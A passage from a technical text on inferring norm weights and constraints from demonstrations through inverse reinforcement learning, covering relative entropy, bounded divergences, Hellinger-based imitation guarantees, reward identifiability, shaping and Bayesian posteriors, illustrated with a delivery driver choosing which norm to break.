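With ε = 0.1, the observer concludes that the driver minds breaking norm 1 less than breaking norm 2. With ε = 0.01, two b's in ten deliveries are too many to be accidents, so the observer concludes that the driver minds breaking the two norms equally. The conclusion changes at about ε = 0.072. An observer who sets ε to a tiny number just to prevent an infinite result is therefore also choosing between these conclusions without noticing.

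The observer could instead fit ε together with the weights. For the driver, this gives ε = 0.4 and a perfect fit. In the fitted model, the driver prefers a but chooses at random on four deliveries out of ten, and half of those random choices are b.

The fit does not determine how far w₁ is below one half. Small changes in the weights on either side of the tie do not change which action is optimal, so the relative entropy is flat there and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The observer has to compare the possible policies one at a time, which is practical in a small problem like Kasenberg and Scheutz's GridWorld, with its four regimes, but not in a large one.

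Mixing in a uniformly random action with probability ε limits the damage from a slip. With k actions, each has a probability of at least ε/k, so no single recorded action can add more than log(k/ε) to the negative log-likelihood. For two actions and ε = 0.1, this limit is 3.0. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 150, a slip whose value is only 0.1 below that of the best action adds about 15, and a worse slip adds more. But the mixture treats all mistakes as equally likely, so under it a driver is as likely to cause a crash on purpose as to waste a minute.

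Mixing random actions into a Boltzmann policy combines the two approaches. The resulting objective is smooth and limits the penalty for each slip, but it is no longer convex and is nearly flat wherever the Boltzmann probability is close to 0 or 1. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study a related form of smoothing for imitation learning and prove that it removes the dependence on how small the model's probabilities can get. Their version needs the demonstrator's action probabilities at each step, which an observer with only a record doesn't have.

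### Measures that cannot be infinite

A third option is to keep the zeros and change the measure of closeness. Three common choices are total variation distance, squared Hellinger distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The total variation distance is at most 1, the squared Hellinger distance at most 2, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence at most log 2. (Some definitions halve the squared Hellinger distance so that its maximum is also 1.) All three are symmetric, so the order of the two policies doesn't matter. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite because M, the average of P and Q, gives positive probability to every action that either P or Q does.

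Relative entropy and these three measures all have the form Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), given by Ghasemipour and colleagues, where f is convex. Relative entropy uses f(u) = u log u. If Q(x) shrinks to zero while P(x) stays fixed, the term for x approaches P(x) times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. For relative entropy, f(u)/u is log u, which grows without bound. The limit is ½ for total variation, 1 for squared Hellinger, and ½ log 2, or 0.347, for Jensen-Shannon. A zero in the model therefore adds a fixed amount to each of these three measures per unit of probability that the demonstrator gives to the missing action.

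Here are all four measures for the driver, with an optimal policy as the model:

| Model | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | D(observed‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a (w₁ below 0.5) | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.075 | infinite |
| even split (w₁ = 0.5) | 0.300 | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.193 |
| always b (w₁ above 0.5) | 0.800 | 1.106 | 0.423 | infinite |

Total variation favours the model that always takes a, but Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance still favour the tie because they heavily penalise the loss of a small probability. For example, lowering the probability of b from 0.2 to 0 adds 0.2 to the squared Hellinger distance, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 0.07. Total variation favours "always a" if the driver took a on more than 75% of deliveries. The threshold is about 83% for Jensen-Shannon, about 85% for Hellinger and 100% for relative entropy.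 A bounded measure can therefore tolerate rare exceptions, but how rare they have to be depends on which measure the observer picks.

A bounded measure gives a search very little guidance when the weights are badly wrong. Suppose the driver always took action a and the model always takes action b. The two supports don't overlap, so all three measures are at their maximum. They stay there if the weights change slightly, so their gradients are zero. Relative entropy is no better in this case, because it is infinite for all weights under which the model always takes b.

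A Boltzmann policy gives every action a nonzero probability, which makes the difference between the measures visible. With β = 10 and w₁ = 0.9, it takes action a with probability 0.0003. The slopes show how quickly each measure would fall if the algorithm lowered w₁.

| Measure | Value | Maximum | Slope with respect to w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(observed‖model) | 8.00 | infinite | 20.0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.96 | 2 | 0.37 |
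| Jensen-Shannon | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.027 |
| Total variation | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.0067 |

Gradient descent on total variation would take steps about 3,000 times smaller than on relative entropy. With β = 150, the slope of the relative entropy is 300, while even the Hellinger slope is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so gradient descent on either bounded measure would not correct weights that started in the wrong order. An observer who wants a bounded measure could first minimise the relative entropy of a Boltzmann model and then use the bounded measure to compare the candidates it finds.

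Relative entropy also provides an upper limit on the bounded measures. Pinsker's inequality, which limited the error for a single outcome in the obstacle example, holds for the total variation as a whole:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

For the driver and the even-handed model, the left side is 0.300 and the right side is 0.310. A similar result for Hellinger distance follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which also proved that relative entropy is never negative:

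D(P‖Q) = −2 Σ P(x) log √(Q(x)/P(x)) ≥ 2 Σ P(x)(1 − √(Q(x)/P(x))) = 2 − 2 Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) = H²(P, Q)

A small relative entropy therefore guarantees small values of the other measures, but not the reverse. If the driver took b once in a thousand deliveries, the squared Hellinger distance to "always a" would be 0.001, but the relative entropy would be infinite.

An infinite relative entropy also makes upper bounds computed from it useless. Ke and colleagues apply one such bound to DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly collects the demonstrator's choice of action in the states the learner reaches. They bound the total variation between the demonstrator's and learner's trajectory distributions by T√(average D(demonstrator‖learner)), where T is the number of steps and the average is over the learner's states. If the learner gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes in one of those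 states, the bound is infinite, even though total variation can't exceed 1.

### Treating a zero as evidence

Sometimes the observer wants an infinite penalty. If a weight or rule really would make an action impossible, seeing that action once proves the weight or rule wrong. If the demonstrator is optimal, the only weights left are those under which every recorded action is optimal. Scobee and Sastry point out that Ng and Russell originally formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a search for rewards of this kind, and that these always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

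Scobee and Sastry apply the idea to constraints. Their method takes the reward function as known and looks for the actions, states or features that the demonstrator must have been avoiding. It starts from the maximum entropy model for environments in which every action has a predictable result. Let C be a set of forbidden state-action pairs. A trajectory that breaks none of these constraints has the probability

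exp(β × total reward)/Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of the same exponentials over all permitted trajectories. Every other trajectory has probability zero.

Forbidding something that the demonstrator never does makes the record more probable, because the probability of the forbidden trajectories is redistributed among the rest. If the forbidden trajectories had total probability m under the current model, the probability of every other trajectory is divided by 1 − m, and D(observed‖model) falls by log(1/(1 − m)). If the constraint removes a recorded trajectory, D becomes infinite. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability under the current model without removing any recorded trajectory.

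For example, suppose the driver could also stop on the pavement (action c), and that a model based only on saving time predicts c with probability 0.6, a with 0.3 and b with 0.1. The record has eight a's, two b's and no c. A ban on c lowers the relative entropy from 0.923 to 0.007, a drop of log 2.5, and makes the ten recorded deliveries about 9,500 times as probable under the model. The record rules out a ban on a or b, because either ban would give an observed action zero probability.

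Without any restriction, the likelihood is highest when the model forbids everything that isn't in the record. Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to prevent this, including considering only a list of plausible constraints and subtracting a penalty for each constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such a penalty in its statement of the problem, with a coefficient that balances fit against the number of constraints. Comparing every combination of constraints would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair. As the number of constraints grows, the guarantee falls towards 63%.

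The algorithm stops when the next constraint would lower the relative entropy by no more than a threshold, which is 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's main tests. By the formula above, a constraint must then remove more than 9.5% of the trajectories that the current model predicts to be added. Scobee and Sastry use relative entropy rather than likelihood here because the likelihood of a record depends on how many demonstrations it contains.

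This also shows how much data the threshold requires. If a candidate constraint is false and would rule out a share m of what the demonstrator does, the chance that n demonstrations all happen to respect it is (1 − m)ⁿ. At the threshold of 0.1, that chance is 37% for ten demonstrations and 0.005% for a hundred. An algorithm that checks many candidate constraints will therefore infer some false ones when it has few demonstrations.

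Scobee and Sastry's tests support this. On a nine-by-nine grid, more demonstrations and a higher threshold both reduced the share of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the relative entropy could be very small even though many of the inferred constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found constraints on a feature, an action and some states that matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move.

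Another experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also added three constraints where there was no obstacle. It didn't mark every cell of the obstacle, but the constraints it found made visits to the unmarked cells unlikely.

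The method requires every demonstration to respect every constraint the observer hopes to find. If the driver stopped on the pavement (c) even once in a thousand deliveries, the algorithm could not infer a ban on c and would keep predicting it 60% of the time. Rejecting a constraint after one violation is reasonable for a limit set by the engine, because a car that exceeds it shows that the observer was wrong about the engine. It is much less reasonable for a speed limit, which a driver can break while it still applies. Scobee and Sastry identify occasional violations as a problem for future work.

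### Penalties in place of prohibitions

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) replaces each prohibition with a penalty. The agent's reward is the known reward minus the penalty for each constraint it breaks, and the method finds the penalties that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. As with norm weights, the algorithm raises a penalty if the model breaks the constraint more often than the demonstrator does.

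With β = 1, the fitted penalty for the driver who stopped on the pavement once in a thousand deliveries is log(1.5 × 999) = 7.3. The model then gives stopping on the pavement a probability of one in a thousand, and one slip no longer cancels the evidence from the other 999 deliveries. If the driver had never stopped there, the likelihood would keep rising as the penalty grew, and no finite penalty would be best. A hard constraint is the limit as the penalty goes to infinity. In practice the observer needs to cap the penalty or stop the search at some point.

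Penalties also help when the environment is unpredictable. In the main tests by Glazier and colleagues, each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. A demonstrator trying to avoid a forbidden cell can still enter it, and under the hard version one such accident would rule out the constraint. Glazier and colleagues note that Scobee and Sastry's method and a later one in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) apply only when actions have predictable results. Their own method builds on maximum causal entropy to remove this restriction, and they report that it performs about as well as earlier ones.

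A penalty can reflect a mild dislike rather than a rule the demonstrator was following. Glazier and colleagues therefore convert each penalty into a probability that it represents a constraint, by comparing it with the standard deviation of the learned rewards. They use these probabilities to compare their results with those of methods that infer hard constraints.

### Why guarantees for imitation use Hellinger distance

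Even when the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, minimising D(observed‖model) can select a policy that gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes. Suppose there are two candidates, one that always takes a and one that takes a with probability 0.999 and b otherwise, and the demonstrator uses the second. A hundred observed actions will contain no b about 90% of the time, and "always a" then has the higher likelihood and is selected. But D(true‖selected) is infinite, because the demonstrator's true policy sometimes takes b. No guarantee of a small relative entropy can therefore hold with high confidence here, even though the two policies differ on only one action in a thousand on average.

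Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid the problem by measuring the outcome in Hellinger distance. They study behavioural cloning and call its maximum likelihood objective, the average of −log model(a | s), the log loss. Suppose there are N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and the record contains n independent trajectories. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

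H²(learned trajectories, demonstrator's trajectories) ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n

With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the two candidates is 0.074. The actual squared distance between "always a" and the demonstrator is 0.001 for each delivery.

The proof shows why Hellinger distance fits maximum likelihood so well. Let q be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and p that of another candidate. On a trajectory drawn from q, the average value of √(p/q) is

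Σ q √(p/q) = Σ √(pq) = 1 − ½H²(p, q)

For n independent trajectories, the average of the product of the square roots √(p/q) is (1 − ½H²)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nH²/2). Maximum likelihood selects p over q only if this product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality that happens with probability at most exp(−nH²/2). Summing exp(−nH²/2) over the N candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the bound. The argument still holds when p gives an observed action zero probability, because √(p/q) is then zero, whereas log(p/q) would be minus infinity.

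Foster and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues that uses relative entropy. That analysis must assume a minimum probability for every action, and its bound grows with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues expect both drawbacks to be unavoidable with relative entropy.

The Hellinger bound also covers infinite sets of policies. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a weighted sum of d known features plus a normalising constant, the squared Hellinger distance is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound therefore depends more on the number of weights than on how many values each weight could take.

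### From Hellinger distance to lost reward

An observer may care less about the distance between two distributions than about how much worse the learned policy performs. Suppose the total reward of any trajectory is between 0 and R. The expected rewards of two policies can then differ by at most R times the total variation between their trajectories. Total variation is never larger than the Hellinger distance, so

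loss in expected reward ≤ R × √H²

This holds for every reward function with that range, including the demonstrator's true one, which the observer does not know. The bound on H² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Foster and colleagues prove a stronger result for demonstrators who always take the same action in a given state at a given step:

loss in expected reward ≤ 4R × H²

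The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With two candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 trajectories, H² is at most 0.00074. The general bound on the loss is then 2.7% of R, and the stronger bound is 0.3%.

The learned policy can lose reward only on trajectories where it disagrees with the demonstrator's policy at some step, so the loss is at most R times the probability of such a disagreement. Both policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever one is in control. Foster and colleagues show that it is at most 4H². Older analyses counted mistakes step by step in the demonstrator's states and then had to allow for the learner drifting into states the demonstrator never visited, which added a factor equal to the number of steps.

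Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, rescaling rewards to keep R the same. As the theory predicts, the learned policy's loss didn't grow with the length of the task.

For a demonstrator who chooses at random, the main part of the bound is √(6σ²H²), where σ² is the average squared difference between the value of the action taken and the average value in that state, summed over the steps of the task. A second part is proportional to R × H², apart from logarithmic factors. Randomness therefore slows learning only to the extent that it affects the demonstrator's reward. If a driver varies only between equally good actions, σ² is zero. If the two actions carry penalties of 0.43 and 0.57 and the driver takes the one with the lower penalty 80% of the time, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.14², or about 0.003.

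These results concern predicted behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They do not guarantee that the weights are right. They also assume that one of the candidates is the demonstrator's true policy. Without that assumption, Foster and colleagues' bound changes a constant and gains the term

2 log(1 + χ²(demonstrator‖best candidate))

where χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), and the best candidate is the one that makes this smallest. Like relative entropy, χ² is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P does. If every candidate has a zero of this kind, the bound is infinite and there is no guarantee, even if one of the candidates is nearly perfect.

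The example of the driver who takes b once in a thousand deliveries shows that this failure is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the candidates are the three policies of the optimal model: always a, always b and an even split. The squared Hellinger distance from the driver's policy to "always a" is 0.001. Once b appears in the record, maximum likelihood must select the even split, whose squared distance is 0.54, more than 500 times as large. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit in general.

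Rohatgi and colleagues also show that their smoothed log loss reduces the ratio to roughly the number of steps in the task, and that no other objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can make it much lower. An estimator developed by Baraud and colleagues compares whole trajectories and keeps the ratio below a constant for tasks of any length. Computing it requires solving a min-max problem over the candidates, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical compared with standard methods.

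## Whether a close fit identifies the weights

If the model is right, some set of weights predicts exactly how the demonstrator chooses. A relative entropy of zero then shows that the fitted weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. We can conclude that they are the demonstrator's own weights only if the weights are identifiable, meaning that no other weights reproduce the behaviour equally well.

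### The scale of the weights

Rescaling all the weights has the same effect on a Boltzmann policy as changing β, so behaviour can identify only β times the weights. The same holds for soft-optimal policies, for which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead fix the sum of the weights, so β must be chosen separately.

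The driver stopped in the cycle lane (a) on eight deliveries out of ten, so a perfect fit requires β(1 − 2w₁) = log 4. The table shows three solutions. Its last column gives each model's prediction for streets where a stop blocks the cycle lane for twice as long, which makes the penalty 2w₁.

| β | w₁ | Probability of a, ordinary street | Probability of a, longer blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
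| 5 | 0.361 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.495 | 0.80 | almost 0 |

More deliveries on ordinary streets can't separate these models, but deliveries on the other streets can. If the driver takes a there 40% of the time, the observer has two equations:

β(w₂ − w₁) = log 4 and β(w₂ − 2w₁) = log(0.4/0.6)

They give βw₁ = 1.79 and βw₂ = 3.18. Since the weights sum to one, β is about 5 and w₁ is 0.36.

An observer who assumes a particular β can mistake carelessness for a difference in values. Suppose two drivers both have w₁ = 0.3, but one has β = 2 and the other β = 10. The first takes a on 69% of deliveries and the second on 98%. An observer who assumes β = 5 for both infers w₁ = 0.42 for the first, more careless driver and 0.10 for the second.

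### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

If the driver always takes a, the relative entropy from the observed policy to a Boltzmann model is

log(1 + exp(−β(1 − 2w₁)))

The relative entropy keeps falling as w₁ decreases to 0. With β = 10, it is 0.127 at w₁ = 0.4, 0.018 at 0.3 and 0.00005 at 0. Yet an optimal driver with any w₁ below one half would produce the same record. The record therefore shows only that w₁ ≤ ½, but minimizing the relative entropy selects w₁ = 0, the most extreme weight available.

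This happens because the model assigns some probability to mistakes. At w₁ = 0.3 and β = 10, it predicts that the driver takes b on 1.8% of deliveries. The driver never takes b, and the only way to lower the predicted rate is to choose weights that make b worse. In two of the regimes in Kasenberg and Scheutz's GridWorld, the ratio of weights has a limit on only one side, and in both the recovered ratio was further from that limit than the true ratio.

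A short record can have the same effect even if the demonstrator makes mistakes. A Boltzmann driver with w₁ = 0.3 and β = 10 has an 83% chance of taking action a on all ten deliveries, and if that happens, the best fit is w₁ = 0.

Gradient descent may stop long before it reaches zero. With the settings from the GridWorld test, a search that starts above one half would stop at about 0.476, where the slope is already tiny, and one that starts at 0.2 would stay there. The recovered weight then depends more on the starting point and the stopping rule than on the driver.

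If the driver also always takes b on the streets with the longer blockage, then 2w₁ ≥ w₂, so w₁ is at least 1/3 and lies between 1/3 and 1/2. With a large β, the fit gives w₁ close to 0.4 wherever the true weight lies in that range, because at 0.4 the preferred action is better by the same amount, 0.2, on both kinds of street. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell deliberately used a similar rule in their early method. Among the rewards that explained the behaviour, it selected those that best separated the demonstrated policy from its alternatives.

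Cao and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour reveals very little about rewards. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, any positive reward for that action and zero for the rest would explain the behaviour. Mistakes that follow the Boltzmann formula are more informative, because their frequency shows how much worse the mistaken action is.

### Different rewards, same policy

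Even knowing β and the exact probability of every action may not be enough to identify the weights. Suppose the driver starts and ends each day at a depot outside a low-emission zone. Let u be the weight on driving into the zone and v the weight on driving out, with no discounting. Every trip in requires a trip out, so u and v affect a route's total penalty only through their sum. Setting (u, v) to (1, 0), (½, ½) or (0, 1) therefore predicts the same behaviour.

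This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed as a way of speeding up reinforcement learning. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the −Φ(s) at each step cancels the γΦ(s′) from the step before, after discounting. The total changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so no policy gains on any other. (In a task with a fixed end, the potential must be zero at the end.) In the driver's case, a potential of ½ inside the zone and 0 outside turns the weights (1, 0) into (½, ½).

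Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known bugs in reinforcement learning to bonuses that break this rule. For example, if the driver gets a bonus for entering the zone but no matching penalty for leaving, the driver could keep collecting reward by going in and out.

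Shaping also leaves Boltzmann and soft-optimal policies unchanged, because it shifts the expected cost of every action in a state by the same amount. For soft-optimal policies, Cao and colleagues show exactly how much this leaves open. The soft-regret proof used the identity

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where r is the reward and V(s) is the highest soft return from s. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only π can put any function of the state in place of V. For each choice, the formula gives exactly one reward function for which π is soft-optimal.

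Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. An environment with nine states and four actions has 36 rewards, but the policy determines only 27 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining nine are the values of V, one for each state.

Adding a convention is one way to get a single answer. Van der Laan and colleagues mention fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select one reward function by least squares but state that this doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity. The selected rewards are the demonstrator's only if the demonstrator's rewards satisfy the convention.

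Some questions have the same answer for every reward function that fits. Shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how much better one policy is than another in the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate differences in total reward between policies, with log π(a | s) in place of the unknown reward.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the driver can serve a customer in the zone or skip the delivery at a cost of 1. With β = 1 and u + v = 1, the model predicts that the driver goes half the time under all three pairs of weights. Now suppose the driver may park inside the zone overnight, and we consider only that day's costs. Going then costs u, and the predicted probability of going is 50% for (1, 0), 62% for (½, ½) and 73% for (0, 1).

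### Other environments and discount factors

An observer who saw what the driver does when overnight parking is allowed could infer u, and then use the older record to infer v. Cao and colleagues generalise this to two soft-optimal agents who have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If these differ enough, an observer who knows both policies can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward.

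A choice between a reward x now and a reward y one step later shows how a second discount factor helps. The log odds of taking x, divided by β, are x − γy. If this quantity is 0.1 for an agent with γ = 0.9, then x = y = 1 fits, but so do x = 0.1 with y = 0 and x = 1.9 with y = 2. For an agent with γ = 0.5, these pairs predict 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so observing the second agent distinguishes between the three pairs.

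In general, setting the two reward formulas equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknown values of V for each state. With nine states and four actions, there are 36 equations in 18 unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that these equations fail to determine the reward when one shaping in the first environment and a different shaping in the second produce the same altered reward, which is then consistent with both policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework for explaining why data from several tasks reduce ambiguity.

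Even when the equations have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policies can make that solution useless. In the example, the observer finds y by dividing the difference between the two measurements by the difference between the discount factors. An error of 0.01 in one measurement changes y by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

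The observer must also know the discount factors and be confident that the rewards are the same. Two people with different patience may well care about different things, so the assumption of shared rewards is easier to defend for one person in two environments.

A deadline can help in the same way. If the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows when the task ends and what the final state is worth, behaviour on the last step depends only on immediate rewards and that known final value, while earlier behaviour also depends on later choices. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the rewards up to a constant. When every action has a predictable result, it does so if the agent can stay put in its starting state, can reach every other state, and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest one. But if a van must alternate between the depot and the street,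 adding c to every reward at the depot and subtracting c/γ from every reward on the street does not change its behaviour.

### How quickly the error shrinks

A reward function with only a few weights leaves less room for shaping, because most shaping rewards are not weighted sums of the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to find the ambiguity that remains when the model is soft-optimal and the rewards are linear in the weights. Let Aᵢ(s, a) be how much more of feature i the agent expects to incur after taking a in s than it does on average from s. If the weights move in a direction x, the curvature of the relative entropy from the observed policy to the model is

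β² Σₜ E[(x₁A₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + xₖAₖ(sₜ, aₜ))²]

where the expectation is over the model's trajectories. The curvature is zero only if the combined features never depend on which action the agent takes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these flat directions are exactly the ones the data cannot identify, and that they are the same whatever the current weights are. An observer who knows the features and the transition probabilities can therefore look for them before collecting any demonstrations.

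In the driver's single choice, raising both weights by the same amount doesn't change the relative entropy, and fixing their sum rules out such changes. But fixing the sum isn't always enough to identify the weights. The GridWorld test included pairs of opposite norms, and for its third regime the algorithm returned the weights (0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019). The weights (0.101, 0.879, 0.019, 0) have the same sum and predict exactly the same behaviour.

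If there are no flat directions, more data brings the fitted weights closer to the best-fitting ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the squared error of the weights in the curvature norm, which multiplies the squared error in each direction by the curvature there. Once the number of trajectories n is large enough, with high probability both this error and the excess relative entropy (the amount by which the fitted model's divergence exceeds the lowest possible) fall in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n, so ten times as much data reduced them about threefold instead of tenfold.

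Classical large-sample theory gives the constants for the simplest case, where some weights reproduce the demonstrator's policy and every action has a predictable result. With d weights free to vary, their squared error, scaled by the curvature of the relative entropy, averages about d/n, and the excess relative entropy averages about half that. For the driver, d = 1, so after a hundred deliveries the excess averages about 0.005.

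Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound for this case. For any method of estimating the weights from the data, there are some true weights for which the squared error is at least a constant times d/n with probability at least one half. This holds even if the observer already knows the weights approximately. The upper bound matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the two need not match when transitions are random.

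The direction of the divergence also matters less near the best-fitting weights. There, the two relative entropies between the fitted and best-fitting models, one in each direction, are within a constant factor of each other and of the squared error in the weights.

These guarantees measure error in the curvature norm, where an error in a weight that hardly affects behaviour counts for little. Such a weight can be far off while the bound holds. For the driver with w₁ + w₂ = 1, the curvature as w₁ changes is 4β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a. The table uses β = 10.

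| True w₁ | Probability of b | Curvature | Deliveries needed for a typical error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.13 | 75,000 |

The more one-sided the choice, the more closely the driver resembles one who never makes mistakes.

These error estimates also assume that β is correct. If the driver takes option a on 80 deliveries out of 100, the observer would report a weight of 0.431 with a standard error of 0.013 at β = 10, or 0.361 with a standard error of 0.025 at β = 5. More deliveries of the same kind would shrink both standard errors without showing which estimate is right.

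### Reporting a range of weights

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best fit. The observer multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the record to get the posterior.

A posterior distribution makes one-sided evidence easier to interpret. Suppose the driver takes option a on all ten deliveries, β is 10 and the prior for w₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best fit is w₁ = 0, but the posterior has a median of 0.18 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.37, so it doesn't rule out a true weight of 0.3.

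If the observer assumes the wrong β, however, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong weights. If the driver is optimal with w₁ = 0.3 and takes a 1,000 times in a row, the same calculation puts 95% of the probability below 0.17, because a Boltzmann driver with β = 10 and w₁ = 0.3 would almost certainly have taken b at least once. The observer can avoid this by treating β as unknown too, with a prior that allows large values.

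Where the data can't distinguish between values, the result depends on the prior. If the observer of the eight-to-two record initially considers β = 2, 5 and 150 equally likely and keeps the uniform prior for w₁, their posterior probabilities are 63%, 36% and 1%, even though all three values allow a perfect fit. The probability of 150 is low because, at that value, only weights very close to one half make an eight-to-two split likely, and a uniform prior gives those weights little probability. A prior for w₁ concentrated near one half could reverse the order.

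If shaping leaves a direction in the weights undetermined, the data do not change beliefs along it. An observer of the zone driver can learn u + v, but for any given total, beliefs about how it divides between u and v stay as they were in the prior. The observer can still use the posterior to see that the prediction for overnight parking could be anywhere from 50% to 73%.

### Posing new dilemmas

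The observer can get more information by changing the choices that the demonstrator faces, and can use relative entropy to decide which choices to offer. The models with β = 2 and β = 5 make identical predictions on ordinary streets, so their relative entropy there is zero. On streets with the longer blockage, the relative entropy from the β = 5 model to the β = 2 model is 0.27 per delivery. If β = 5 is right, ten deliveries there would typically favour it over β = 2 by a factor of about 15.

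New dilemmas are especially useful with a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. Suppose an optimal driver has w₁ = 0.3 and the observer can vary how long stopping in the cycle lane blocks it. If it blocks the lane for k times as long as usual, the two actions tie at w₁ = 1/(1 + k). The observer starts out knowing only that w₁ is at most one half:

- With k = 3, the tie is at 0.25. The driver takes b, so w₁ is at least 0.25.
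- With k = 1.67, the tie is at 0.375. The driver takes a, so w₁ is at most 0.375.
- With k = 2.2, the tie is at 0.3125. The driver takes a again, so w₁ is between 0.25 and 0.3125.

Each new choice halves the range, whereas repeating the original choice would never narrow it. Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who proved a related result for rewards that depend only on the state. An observer who can choose suitable environments can identify these rewards up to their scale and an added constant, even if the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

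The two approaches work well together because a posterior shows which weights are still uncertain, and so which dilemma to pose next. The observer can also show the demonstrator two possible courses of action, ask which is better and update the posterior after each answer. This assumes that people's answers match what they would do.

New dilemmas help only if the weights stay the same across situations and someone can arrange the dilemmas. An observer who has only old recordings can at most look for occasions when the circumstances happened to differ. Staging a conflict may be unacceptable when the norm is serious. For example, nobody should endanger a person to find out how much a driver minds causing an injury. In such cases the observer has to rely on hypothetical questions or on conflicts that have already occurred.

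## What happens when the demonstrator does not choose as the model assumes

If no choice of weights reproduces the demonstrator's policy, the model is misspecified. Minimising relative entropy then returns the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to the observed behaviour, as measured by relative entropy in the chosen direction. These best-fitting weights may differ from the demonstrator's, and more data only makes the estimate of the best-fitting weights more precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for this in their guarantee by measuring the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, from the best-fitting weights rather than the demonstrator's.

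A model can also be wrong about how weights turn into choices and still fit perfectly. This error is harder to notice because the relative entropy is zero.

### Random slips

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly has to break either norm 1 or norm 2, and considers norm 2 graver. The demonstrator picks at random 5% of the time, whatever is at stake, and otherwise always spares norm 2. Half of the random picks break norm 2, so the demonstrator breaks it in 2.5% of choices. A Boltzmann model matches this rate if

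β(w₂ − w₁) = log(0.975/0.025) = log 39 ≈ 3.66

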